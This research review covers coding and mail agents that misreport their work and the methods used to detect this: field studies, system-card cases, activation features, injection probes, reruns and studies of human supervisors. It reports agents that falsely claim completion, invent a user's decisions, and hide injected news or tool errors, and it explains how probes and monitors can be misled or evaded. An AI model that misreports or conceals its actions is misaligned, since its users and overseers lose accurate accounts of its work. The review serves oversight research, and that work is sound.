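An episode can have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Inaccurate reporting usually meant claiming success too early. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked, and the agent replied that all ten parts of the task were complete. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column.

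In 90.5% of all episodes, the only harm was lost effort or trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems was falling, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. The increase in share was not statistically significant within either of the two kinds of coding tool that Tang and colleagues compared.

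They also found that, of the problems shown being resolved in a session, the agent fixed 91.5% after an objection and only 3.0% without prompting. Much of this difference comes from their method, which would rarely have captured cases where an agent corrected its own report before the developer noticed anything.

### What the false claims were about

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined the reporting problems more closely in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations, kept cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, and classified 339 claims.

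Most of these claims (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed the work to the wrong branch. Other claims misdescribed what the agent had done or observed (13.3%), or gave an unsupported technical explanation (12.4%). In the remaining category (8.3%), the evidence was real but was about something else. For example, an agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check had been run on the old version.

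The unsupported claims in these examples are hard to catch by looking for matching log entries, because the tests, the push and the health check all appear in the logs. A supervisor would have to notice that they didn't establish what the agent claimed.

Sorting out a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded activity. The average was nearly 13 minutes because some cases took far longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. The software failures themselves may explain part of that difference.

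### Problems that nobody noticed

Cases that depend on a complaint are a biased sample, because developers can complain only about what they notice. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude problems that developers worked around without complaining. Yang and colleagues narrowed the sample further by requiring an admission from the agent, which excludes cases where the agent kept defending a false claim. Omissions are especially likely to be undercounted. Someone who uses a feature will usually discover that an agent falsely claimed it works, but a developer may never find out that an agent opened a file of passwords and didn't mention it.

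Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated the size of this bias in ordinary chatbot conversations. They had a model assess 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of the conversations were a single question and answer, so the user had no chance to object in a later message. Among longer conversations, the share fell to about half. All of these chats were with old models and involved no agents.

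Yang and colleagues also compared a random sample of 435 reports with the logs, whether or not anyone had complained, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In Tang and colleagues' data, inaccurate reporting accounts for roughly 3,600 episodes, so even if no session had more than one, it would affect at most 18% of sessions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different mixes of tools and different definitions, but it suggests that researchers who count only complaints could miss at least half of the problem.

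The 37% includes small errors, such as a wrong count of files. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research group Transluce (2026) counted only severe cases, in which the agent misled its user blatantly or with serious consequences. Transluce used a model to review whole transcripts and found severe overstatements of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview its user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user found out only because they wondered why nobody had asked them anything.

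Both rates concern misleading claims. Transluce found omissions harder to detect, because the model had to check the entire transcript for something the agent should have done or mentioned. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector that caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But it examines the claims in a report, so it would have nothing to check if the agent left out an action. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents only to avoid false claims would encourage them to say less.

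### How the field data compare with the experiments

The field studies support the experiments on false claims of completeness. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have read every file when they had not. In Yang and colleagues' classification, the largest group of claims (110 of the 339) wrongly presented work as complete.

Nearly all of the evidence on important omissions still comes from experiments. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, 49 of 62 reports left out a security problem. The researchers had planted the problem, so they knew in advance what the user needed to hear. Nobody has established how often comparable problems occur in real sessions, or how often they go unreported.

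The field studies also use overlapping data, so they are less independent than they appear. Three of them rely wholly or largely on SWE-chat, and Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of their sessions from it. SWE-chat's contributors are early adopters who work in public, and about 69% of its data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. *AgentLogs* (2026) provides a much larger collection of 635,886 sessions from popular GitHub projects, gathered without relying on developers to opt in. Its logs include the arguments and results of every tool call, so researchers could use it to measure how often agents report network requests or deletions.

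But these sessions are about coding too. The 5,851-session study looked for data on other kinds of work and considered two datasets of agents operating phones and computers. One recorded the agents' actions and screen positions but none of their text, so there was no report to compare with the log. There was not enough time to process the other.

Findings about coding may not apply to an assistant that reads email or searches the web. Programmers can run the code, and a false claim often produces an error within minutes. A user whose assistant has hidden an email about a deadline gets no error message, so complaints would probably reveal even less about that kind of work.

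## Evidence from model internals and repeated runs

A trace of the mail assistant's run can't prove that the marketing email caused the change to the deadline email. Researchers look for this kind of influence by examining the model's internal activity or by running the agent again with part of the content removed. The model's written reasoning would be easier to check, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, for the UK AI Security Institute) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, and that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what a model is doing.

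### News that the user never heard

In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described in unusual detail an omission by an early snapshot, a version of the model from partway through training. In the test, another AI system, the auditor, played the user and invented the results of the model's tool calls.

According to the model's instructions, the software would remove tool calls and their results before the user saw the reply. The simulated user casually asked what the model would most like to look up. The model chose interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and searched the web. The auditor returned invented news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. In one, a former researcher said that the company's safety mission was dead.

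The reply contained none of this. The model wrote that it was "looking at recent developments" and that the research was progressing in interesting ways, then described work it already knew about from training. The user would have taken this summary for the results of the search, so the model did more than leave something out. Anthropic considers this the most concerning single example of deceptive behaviour it saw during the model's training.

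In a similar case, the auditor made a formatting error, so another early snapshot received two versions of the same file. One contained harmless tips about using the computer, and the other instructions for escaping containment and avoiding retraining. The model told the user only about the tips.

Anthropic's explanation is that it had trained the model to ignore malformed or suspicious tool results as a defence against prompt injection, and that the model had also learned not to mention them. To test this, its researchers examined the model's internals.

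### Sparse autoencoder features

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because a single concept usually involves many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large stock:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

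Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token. A feature is active where its strength is above zero. Anthropic's autoencoder had about three million features and worked on activations from the model's middle layer.

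The features come without names, so researchers find the passages that activate a feature most strongly and choose a label that fits them. For the features that Anthropic associates with prompt injection, the top passages were users' attempts to override a model's instructions.

One of these features became active when the model read the invented news. A feature labelled "ignoring prompt injections" became active before the reply began and stayed active while the model wrote, together with one labelled "fake explanations". Anthropic also found an active feature for "holding back one's true thoughts". It infers that the model had identified the news as an injection and internally represented its silence as concealment.

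The researchers then monitored the same features in a random sample of training transcripts and found the pattern again in some of them. In one, the model had ignored an injected instruction to write in capital letters and hadn't mentioned it. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but without a count it doesn't show how common the behavior was.

Anthropic also had the model continue the transcripts in voices other than the assistant's. In one method, the model wrote the user's next message. One imagined user asked whether the search had returned anything surprising, then claimed to be a researcher who had planted the false stories. In the other, Anthropic placed the transcript in a document analysing it, and the model continued the analysis. Most analyses approvingly described the reply as resistance to manipulation, but 12 of 30 also described the omission as a problem.

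For the file with two versions, none of the analyses mentioned a problem, but 5 of 10 imagined users expressed concern. All 10 did when Anthropic started the users' messages with "Why are you", though those words already make a complaint likely. The samples show that the model could criticise the reply when it had the whole transcript, but they are weaker evidence of what it was computing while it wrote the reply.

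### How much the features prove

A feature's label is an interpretation and may be inaccurate. According to the same system card, a feature that Anthropic had labelled as fraud or deception was often active when the model was playing a human character, even in a harmless role-play. Anthropic could not tell whether the model was considering the possibility of deception or regarded the role-play as deceptive. The "fake explanations" feature might similarly have been responding partly to the fake news that the model had just read.

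A feature can also be active without causing the behaviour. When Anthropic studied whether its models behave differently in tests, it suppressed the internal representations involved and checked whether the behaviour changed. It reports no such intervention for the omitted news. It also does not report a matching run in which the user could see the search results, so the effect of that instruction is unknown.

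The news was fabricated, so the model was right to distrust it, and a faithful summary would have passed on a false story. Anthropic considers it desirable in many cases, and undesirable in others, for the model to say nothing about an injection it ignored. Whether products should announce such injections is partly a design question. But Anthropic does not want the model to represent its silence as hiding something from the user.

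The printed search results contain claims about Anthropic but no instructions, so they would not count as indirect prompt injection as the term has been used so far. If training against injections caused the omission, that training affected how the model handled surprising news as well as planted instructions. A model that does this might also suppress a true report that looked suspicious, and the user would get the same confident summary. However, the evidence comes from early snapshots, and Anthropic saw no sign of broader concealment in the model.

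### A tool result that the model corrected

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a related pattern in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

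The researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception, which made them suspect that the model intended to deceive. They then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the model's output. The graph showed that the tool result pushed the model towards a number ending in 92. However, the model had already done its own calculation while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and this pushed it more strongly towards a number ending in 91.

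Deception-related features did become active, but on the tokens after the model had written 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its description for the next token was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic concludes that the model gave the corrected number because of its earlier calculation and only afterwards registered that its report was misleading.

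A monitor that looked only for active deception features would have flagged a real misreport here but suggested the wrong cause. In the Opus 4.5 omission, the feature for ignoring injections was active before the reply, which fits Anthropic's explanation better, but Anthropic does not report an attribution graph for that case. A supervisor with the log could have found the Opus 4.6 error more easily by comparing the two numbers.

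Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations in training transcripts. Anthropic also trains Claude to explain its own activations in words, using a method called *natural language autoencoders*. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, these explanations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The explanations are easier to read than a list of features, but they are a model's interpretation and could be wrong.

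### Probes for planted instructions

A supervisor who only wants to know whether a tool result contains an injection doesn't need millions of features. Researchers can label a set of examples, record the model's activations on each one and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to tell them apart:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

The h values are activations, the w values are weights that the researchers fit to the examples, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the sum into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. A developer can use a probe to screen every tool result and send the suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second language model. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses injection probes in many of its products.

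Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes in Dong, Liu and colleagues' *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on multi-step agents.

Kale and Vishwanath found that such scores can be misleading. They built a formula from seven numbers, such as how many steps the agent had taken and how long the latest tool result was. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 without reading the text or using anything from inside the model. In the standard tests, based on AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool results longer, so a probe can do well by tracking position and length. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*,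 had already described the problem for an agent that operates a computer, where a similar formula scored a perfect 1.000.

In a harder test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also used look-alikes, which kept the formatting of the attacker's request but replaced its text with a harmless notice, and harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table gives the share of cases that the probes flagged, as a median across six open-weight models.

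| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text, without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

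At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged most of the harmless cases, while the new probes were much more selective but missed about two in five plain-text attacks in applications they had not been trained on. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of normal tool results from the training applications, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in the training applications and 82% in new ones.

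False alarms add work to the second check. If 1% of tool results contained an attack, the standard probes at their default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million results to the second check, compared with 74,000 for the new probes. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours for the standard probes and 21 hours for the new ones. Injections on the public web are far rarer than 1%, so almost all of these checks would be on harmless text.

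It is also unclear how much the model's activations add. A simple classifier that read only the text of the tool results told attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did, though it was worse at catching plain-text attacks. In new applications, it caught fewer of the successful attacks than the probe (38% against 82%) when both used thresholds from their training applications, but more (87% against 74%) when Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold on the new application's own traffic.

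These probes detect whether an agent has been exposed to an injection, even if the agent doesn't obey it. With the template used for the test cases, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who know about the probe and write text to evade it. Other researchers have shown that monitors of this kind can be evaded this way.

### Probes for false reports

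Researchers can use the same technique to look for mismatches between an agent's work and its report. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, October 2026) describes probes trained to detect cases where an agent claims or strongly implies that it completed a task when its trace doesn't support this. An agent that can't open a file and uses another source instead counts as honest only if it discloses the substitution.

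The study covers 3,210 runs from three small open-weight models. The tools worked normally in some tasks, but other tasks were impossible because, for example, a file was unreadable or a download was unavailable. People judged the reports from the impossible tasks, and 940 runs ended in a false claim of completion.

The probe combines the model's activations from the first step, the last few steps before the report and the report step itself. The first step matters because it contains the user's original request. The probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the model. The best language-model judges, which read the agent's answer and trace instead of its activations, scored between 0.83 and 0.84. The probe's risk score was already higher during runs that would end in a false claim, so software could intervene before the user received the report.

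MCAIR has the agent review its own history whenever the score passes 0.5. On two of the models, this reduced the average share of false reports from 57% to 16%. People also judged these results, so the evidence of improvement doesn't depend on the probe's scores.

| Model and instructions | False reports without MCAIR | False reports with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
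| Gemma3-12B, told to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report failures | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Instructions to be honest helped a great deal without any probe. Part of MCAIR's additional benefit may come from making the agent check its work rather than from the probe. The comparisons did not include an agent that had to review every report regardless of its score, so they don't show how much the probe itself contributed.

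Kale and Vishwanath's findings raise a further concern that a probe could score well on MCAIR's data partly by recognising that a task had gone wrong, because every run on a working task counted as honest. Distinguishing an honest report of failure from a false report of success is harder, and the overall score combines performance on both. Xu and colleagues showed that the probe works with instructions it had not seen in training, but those tests included the same kinds of working and impossible tasks.

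MCAIR also might not catch an unreported action. An agent could complete the user's task and truthfully say so without mentioning that it also emailed a stranger. The probe checks whether the claim of completion is supported and was not trained to find actions the agent leaves out of its report.

### Running the mail assistant again

Researchers can test influence more directly by changing what the agent reads. Suppose a developer has the complete trace of the mail assistant's run and suspects that the passage in the marketing email influenced it. The developer restores the conversation to just after the messages arrived, replaces the passage with ordinary advertising text of about the same length, and lets the model continue.

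One rerun is not enough, as Gray Swan's repeated attacks showed, so the developer runs each version 20 times, with invented results as follows:

| Version of the inbox | Runs that mark the deadline email as read | Runs that mention the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Planted passage replaced | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Harmless newsletter text replaced | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

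With the passage, 18 of 20 runs mark the deadline email as read, compared with 1 of 20 without it. The third row, a control, shows that changing arbitrary text in the inbox has little effect.

The last column is especially useful because it shows that the passage caused both the omission and the change of status. But reruns can't show that the influence was improper. Replacing the deadline email would also change the summary, as it should, so the developer still has to compare each influence with what the user wanted.

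The reruns must use stored copies of the messages and simulated tools. If the assistant opened the live mailbox again, it would find the deadline email marked as read, and it might repeat the harmful action. Even with good copies, the reruns show how the model tends to behave with that input, so they make it very likely, but not certain, that the passage caused the original action. If the model sometimes marks the email as read without the passage, it could have done so on that occasion too.

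If two emails contained the same planted instruction, replacing either one alone might change nothing, and the developer could wrongly clear both. Testing every combination of 40 emails would take about a trillion (2⁴⁰) versions, so context attribution methods test only a sample. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes random parts of the context, measures how the probability of the original response changes, and fits a simple formula that adds up the estimated influence of each part. This formula can still misjudge two emails that duplicate each other.

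MELON, a defence that Kaijie Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, hides the user's request instead. It runs the agent a second time with the same retrieved content but replaces the user's task with a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the content, and MELON treats it as an attack. For example, the mail assistant might still mark the deadline email as read without the user's request for urgent messages, which would expose the planted instruction. Because MELON compares tool calls, it would not detect a passage that only told the assistant to leave the deadline out of its summary. It could also raise a false alarm when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email.

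### Who can use these methods

Features and probes require access to the model's activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record them, but for a model like Claude or Gemini, usually only the company that runs it can. A business that uses such a model through an ordinary interface can't build its own probe and depends on the provider to share any alarms. Researchers also need many suitable examples, and Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that a probe from one application may miss attacks in another.

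A developer can do reruns on a closed model because they don't require activations. The developer needs the same version of the model and the full trace, including the text the tools returned. With Anthropic's search tool, the developer cannot remove a single passage from a page because of the encryption. An audit team with only OpenTelemetry's default logs could not do reruns at all.

Users can delete a suspicious email and repeat their request, but they would first have to know which email to suspect.

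## Studies of people who supervise agents

A user with the mail assistant's full trace could find both the planted passage and the call that marked the deadline email as read. But people often miss things on the screen, and several research teams have studied how this happens when people supervise agents. Most of their studies are small, and most involve an agent's ordinary mistakes rather than planted instructions.

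### Looking for errors in a trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues describe three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows a trace of its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. In another task, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The trace listed three items as added while the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the trace. Participants found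 the traces wordy and repetitive, and several checked only the final result.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants recognized wrong answers from the agent in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

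In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and compared this interface with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of the table were calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
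| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |

The rise in accuracy comes from two correct answers that participants rejected with the original interface. They caught the same number of errors with both interfaces, but when they missed an error, they were noticeably more confident with the new one. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were so few participants, and its 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero.

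One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's own account. The researchers wrote it by hand, and they gave a requirement a green tick even if the agent had falsely claimed in its trace to have met it. To catch a false claim, the participant would have had to check the screenshots or the website.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a better result for a different interface. Eight participants answered questions about agents' traces, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93% while the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds. Participants had to locate particular information, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people whether an answer was right. A good display may well help a supervisor who already knows what to look for, but the user of the mail assistant has no reason to ask whether it changed an email's status.

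### What developers check

Developers who use agents every week also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The developers put much of their effort into the start of a task, when they wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One said that correcting an agent that had gone off course seldom worked, so it was easier to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

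The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes. They found the agent's code harder to review than their own, partly because they had not written it and partly because each correction could change other parts, so they had to read everything again.

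To save time, many supervisors relied on the agent's plan to know what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on the plan looks especially risky because *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that when agents depart from their plans, their reports tend to describe the work as closer to the plan than it was.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, also saw participants concentrate their effort at the start of a task. They asked four software engineers to have an agent write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four paid close attention during planning. Once the agent began writing code and running tools, two of them looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two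 could explain what the first one did.

Four people are too few to estimate how common this is. The number of functions is also a poor test of supervision, since an engineer can check a script's results without counting its functions. The engineer who noticed inconsistencies in the output corrected the agent. But checking the output only catches faults that are visible there, so it would have missed a script that produced the right Excel file and also sent a copy elsewhere.

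*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a larger study with 36 participants, found that people overseeing an agent's code had trouble with silent defects. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. A supervisor's activity and confidence are therefore weak signs that the supervision is working.

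### Stepping in while the agent works

A supervisor may discover a problem too late, after the agent has already sent an email or paid a bill. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person was involved.

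The way supervision was arranged affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one once it was visible. Plan-based arrangements were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's success at intervening to the same degree. Intervention also depended on whether participants recognised that a risky moment required a decision from them. A stop button does little if the harmful step, such as marking an email as read, looks like all the others.

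*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study by the research institute Data & Society, concludes that people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can do, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it and can intervene in time. It warns that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources for the job. Users may then take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

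People step in more as they gain experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, which summarises a report that Anthropic published in February 2026, automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks and when something seems unusual.

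One plausible explanation is that these users have stopped checking every step and now watch for trouble instead. But the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who keep using the product for hundreds of sessions may have been different from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. An interruption rate also reflects only the problems people noticed.

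### Approval prompts

With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

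The approval rate alone can't establish whether a user is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the requests, and someone who never read any would approve 100%. A user who approves 97% might be careless, or might be rejecting every dangerous request along with some harmless ones.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that the same people do exercise judgement when a request contains something to consider. However, rejecting a plan may only mean the user wants a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

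Users' settings are somewhat better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

The best evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so repetition probably made people less careful.

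Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). People refused six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so also asking the user would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers worked in a special environment, so a deleted folder would not have harmed their own projects. Developers might be more careful with their own code. But the command was fully visible and plainly dangerous, whereas a planted instruction can lead to an action that looks routine. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary work.

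Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work people did in each mode. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it was explaining why it would make auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

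Anthropic was more cautious in its March article. An early version of the automatic reviewer had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully checked every action might be worse off with auto mode, and it advised against replacing careful review of important systems with it. Its experiment suggests that few people keep reviewing that carefully for long.

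Neither method gives the user much information about retrieved content. Claude Code can read files without asking, and the automatic reviewer described in March did not receive the results of tool calls. Anthropic withheld them so that planted text could not influence the reviewer's decisions. A separate detector examined the results but sent its warnings to the agent. A user who wanted to know what Claude had read had to rely on the display.

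### The dispute over Claude Code's display

Until early 2026, Claude Code listed the files it opened and the patterns it searched for. Anthropic then shortened this display to a line such as "Read 3 files", and users who wanted the names had to ask for more detail.

Users objected on the project's public issue tracker, and Anthropic revised the design several times in response. When the argument reached the programmers' forum Hacker News on 11 February, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the design more fully. He wrote that early versions of the agent could work alone for less than 30 seconds, but newer ones often ran for minutes, hours or days. Their output could overwhelm people, especially in a terminal, which has little space and only one font size. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display for more than a month before its release, and he said most users preferred it.

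Cherny acknowledged that the design had failed some users. By then, Anthropic had changed an existing setting, verbose mode, to restore the file names without the model's full reasoning. He also promised to remove subagents' lengthy output from that mode in the next release. The short display remained the default. Five days later, The Register ran the headline *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, which reflects the critics' mood fairly well but omits this concession.

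The critics' best argument was that seeing which files Claude opened let them catch misunderstandings early, which the number of files did not. One technology chief with a large codebase explained that files with "payment" in their names could belong to entirely different parts of the business. He could tell from the ones Claude opened in the first few seconds whether it had understood the request. If it had, he could move on to something else. Another user had often saved time and money by interrupting Claude at this stage to supply missing context.

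A blind developer raised a different problem, which was that a screen reader speaks every line in order, while sighted users can skip text they don't need. The old list of file names had been a workable compromise, but the developer now had to choose between too little information and far too much. Cherny replied that the revised verbose mode should solve this.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study struggled with long traces, which supports Anthropic's concern about clutter. But file names take up little space and can reveal a mistake while it is still easy to fix. Cherny gave no figures for users' preferences, and the critics offered only their own experience. Since Anthropic already measures how often users interrupt Claude, it could test whether people with the shorter display interrupt later or less often.

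Anthropic reduced the display again in the spring. Its release notes list summaries of the model's reasoning as off by default in interactive sessions. Cherny said this was because most people don't look at the reasoning, and that leaving out the summaries also makes the product respond faster. Users can turn the summaries back on.

File names would help supervisors notice that an agent was opening the wrong files. They would be less help in spotting a planted instruction, because a file with an ordinary name can contain one. For the mail assistant, the most useful detail would be the name of the item it changed. A user might ignore "Updated 1 message" but would probably notice "Marked 'Contract deadline' as read".

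### How long a full review would take

Fuller displays still have to compete for the supervisor's time. The median coding session in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* contained 59 actions. If a developer spent 20 seconds on each, reviewing the session would take:

59 × 20 seconds = 1,180 seconds, or about 20 minutes

The figure of 20 seconds per action is an assumption. At five seconds per action, the review would take about five minutes, and at a minute per action it would take almost an hour. At 20 seconds per action, someone who ran ten such sessions a day would need more than three hours to review them, which would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

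A supervisor may be able to recognise a routine file search in twenty seconds, but probably needs longer to check a long web page or a complicated command. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

Reviewing only selected actions would take far less time. At 20 seconds each, all 355,942 actions in the 5,851-session study would take nearly 2,000 hours to review, while the 1,148 commands that are hard to undo would take a little over six. But this only helps if the selection includes the right actions. A filter for commands that are hard to undo would skip the change to the deadline email, because the user could reverse it with one click after finding out about it.

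### Planted instructions and ordinary users

None of these studies tested whether ordinary users notice when retrieved content causes an agent to take an action it does not report. Most participants were programmers or employees of technology companies, and the faults in the studies were mistakes in answers, defects in code or openly dangerous commands.

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested six kinds of attack on six agents and 39 people, using 234 web pages that included instructions in small print. The agents were highly vulnerable, and people fell for many of the attacks too. A person who sees the same page as the agent therefore may not always protect the agent. But the mail assistant's user may never see the marketing email, and has to detect the problem from a list of other messages.

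In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. All the tasks were on websites designed to manipulate visitors. The researchers did not tell participants what they were studying, so participants had no special reason to look for manipulation. A similar method would work for studying planted instructions, but the manipulation in this study was in the websites' interfaces, which participants could see directly.

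It is hard to predict from the existing results how well email users would notice an agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told participants to judge whether each answer was correct. Someone reading an agent's list of urgent emails gets no such instruction and would probably be less suspicious. But people know their own affairs, and someone expecting a message about a contract might notice at once that the summary didn't mention it.

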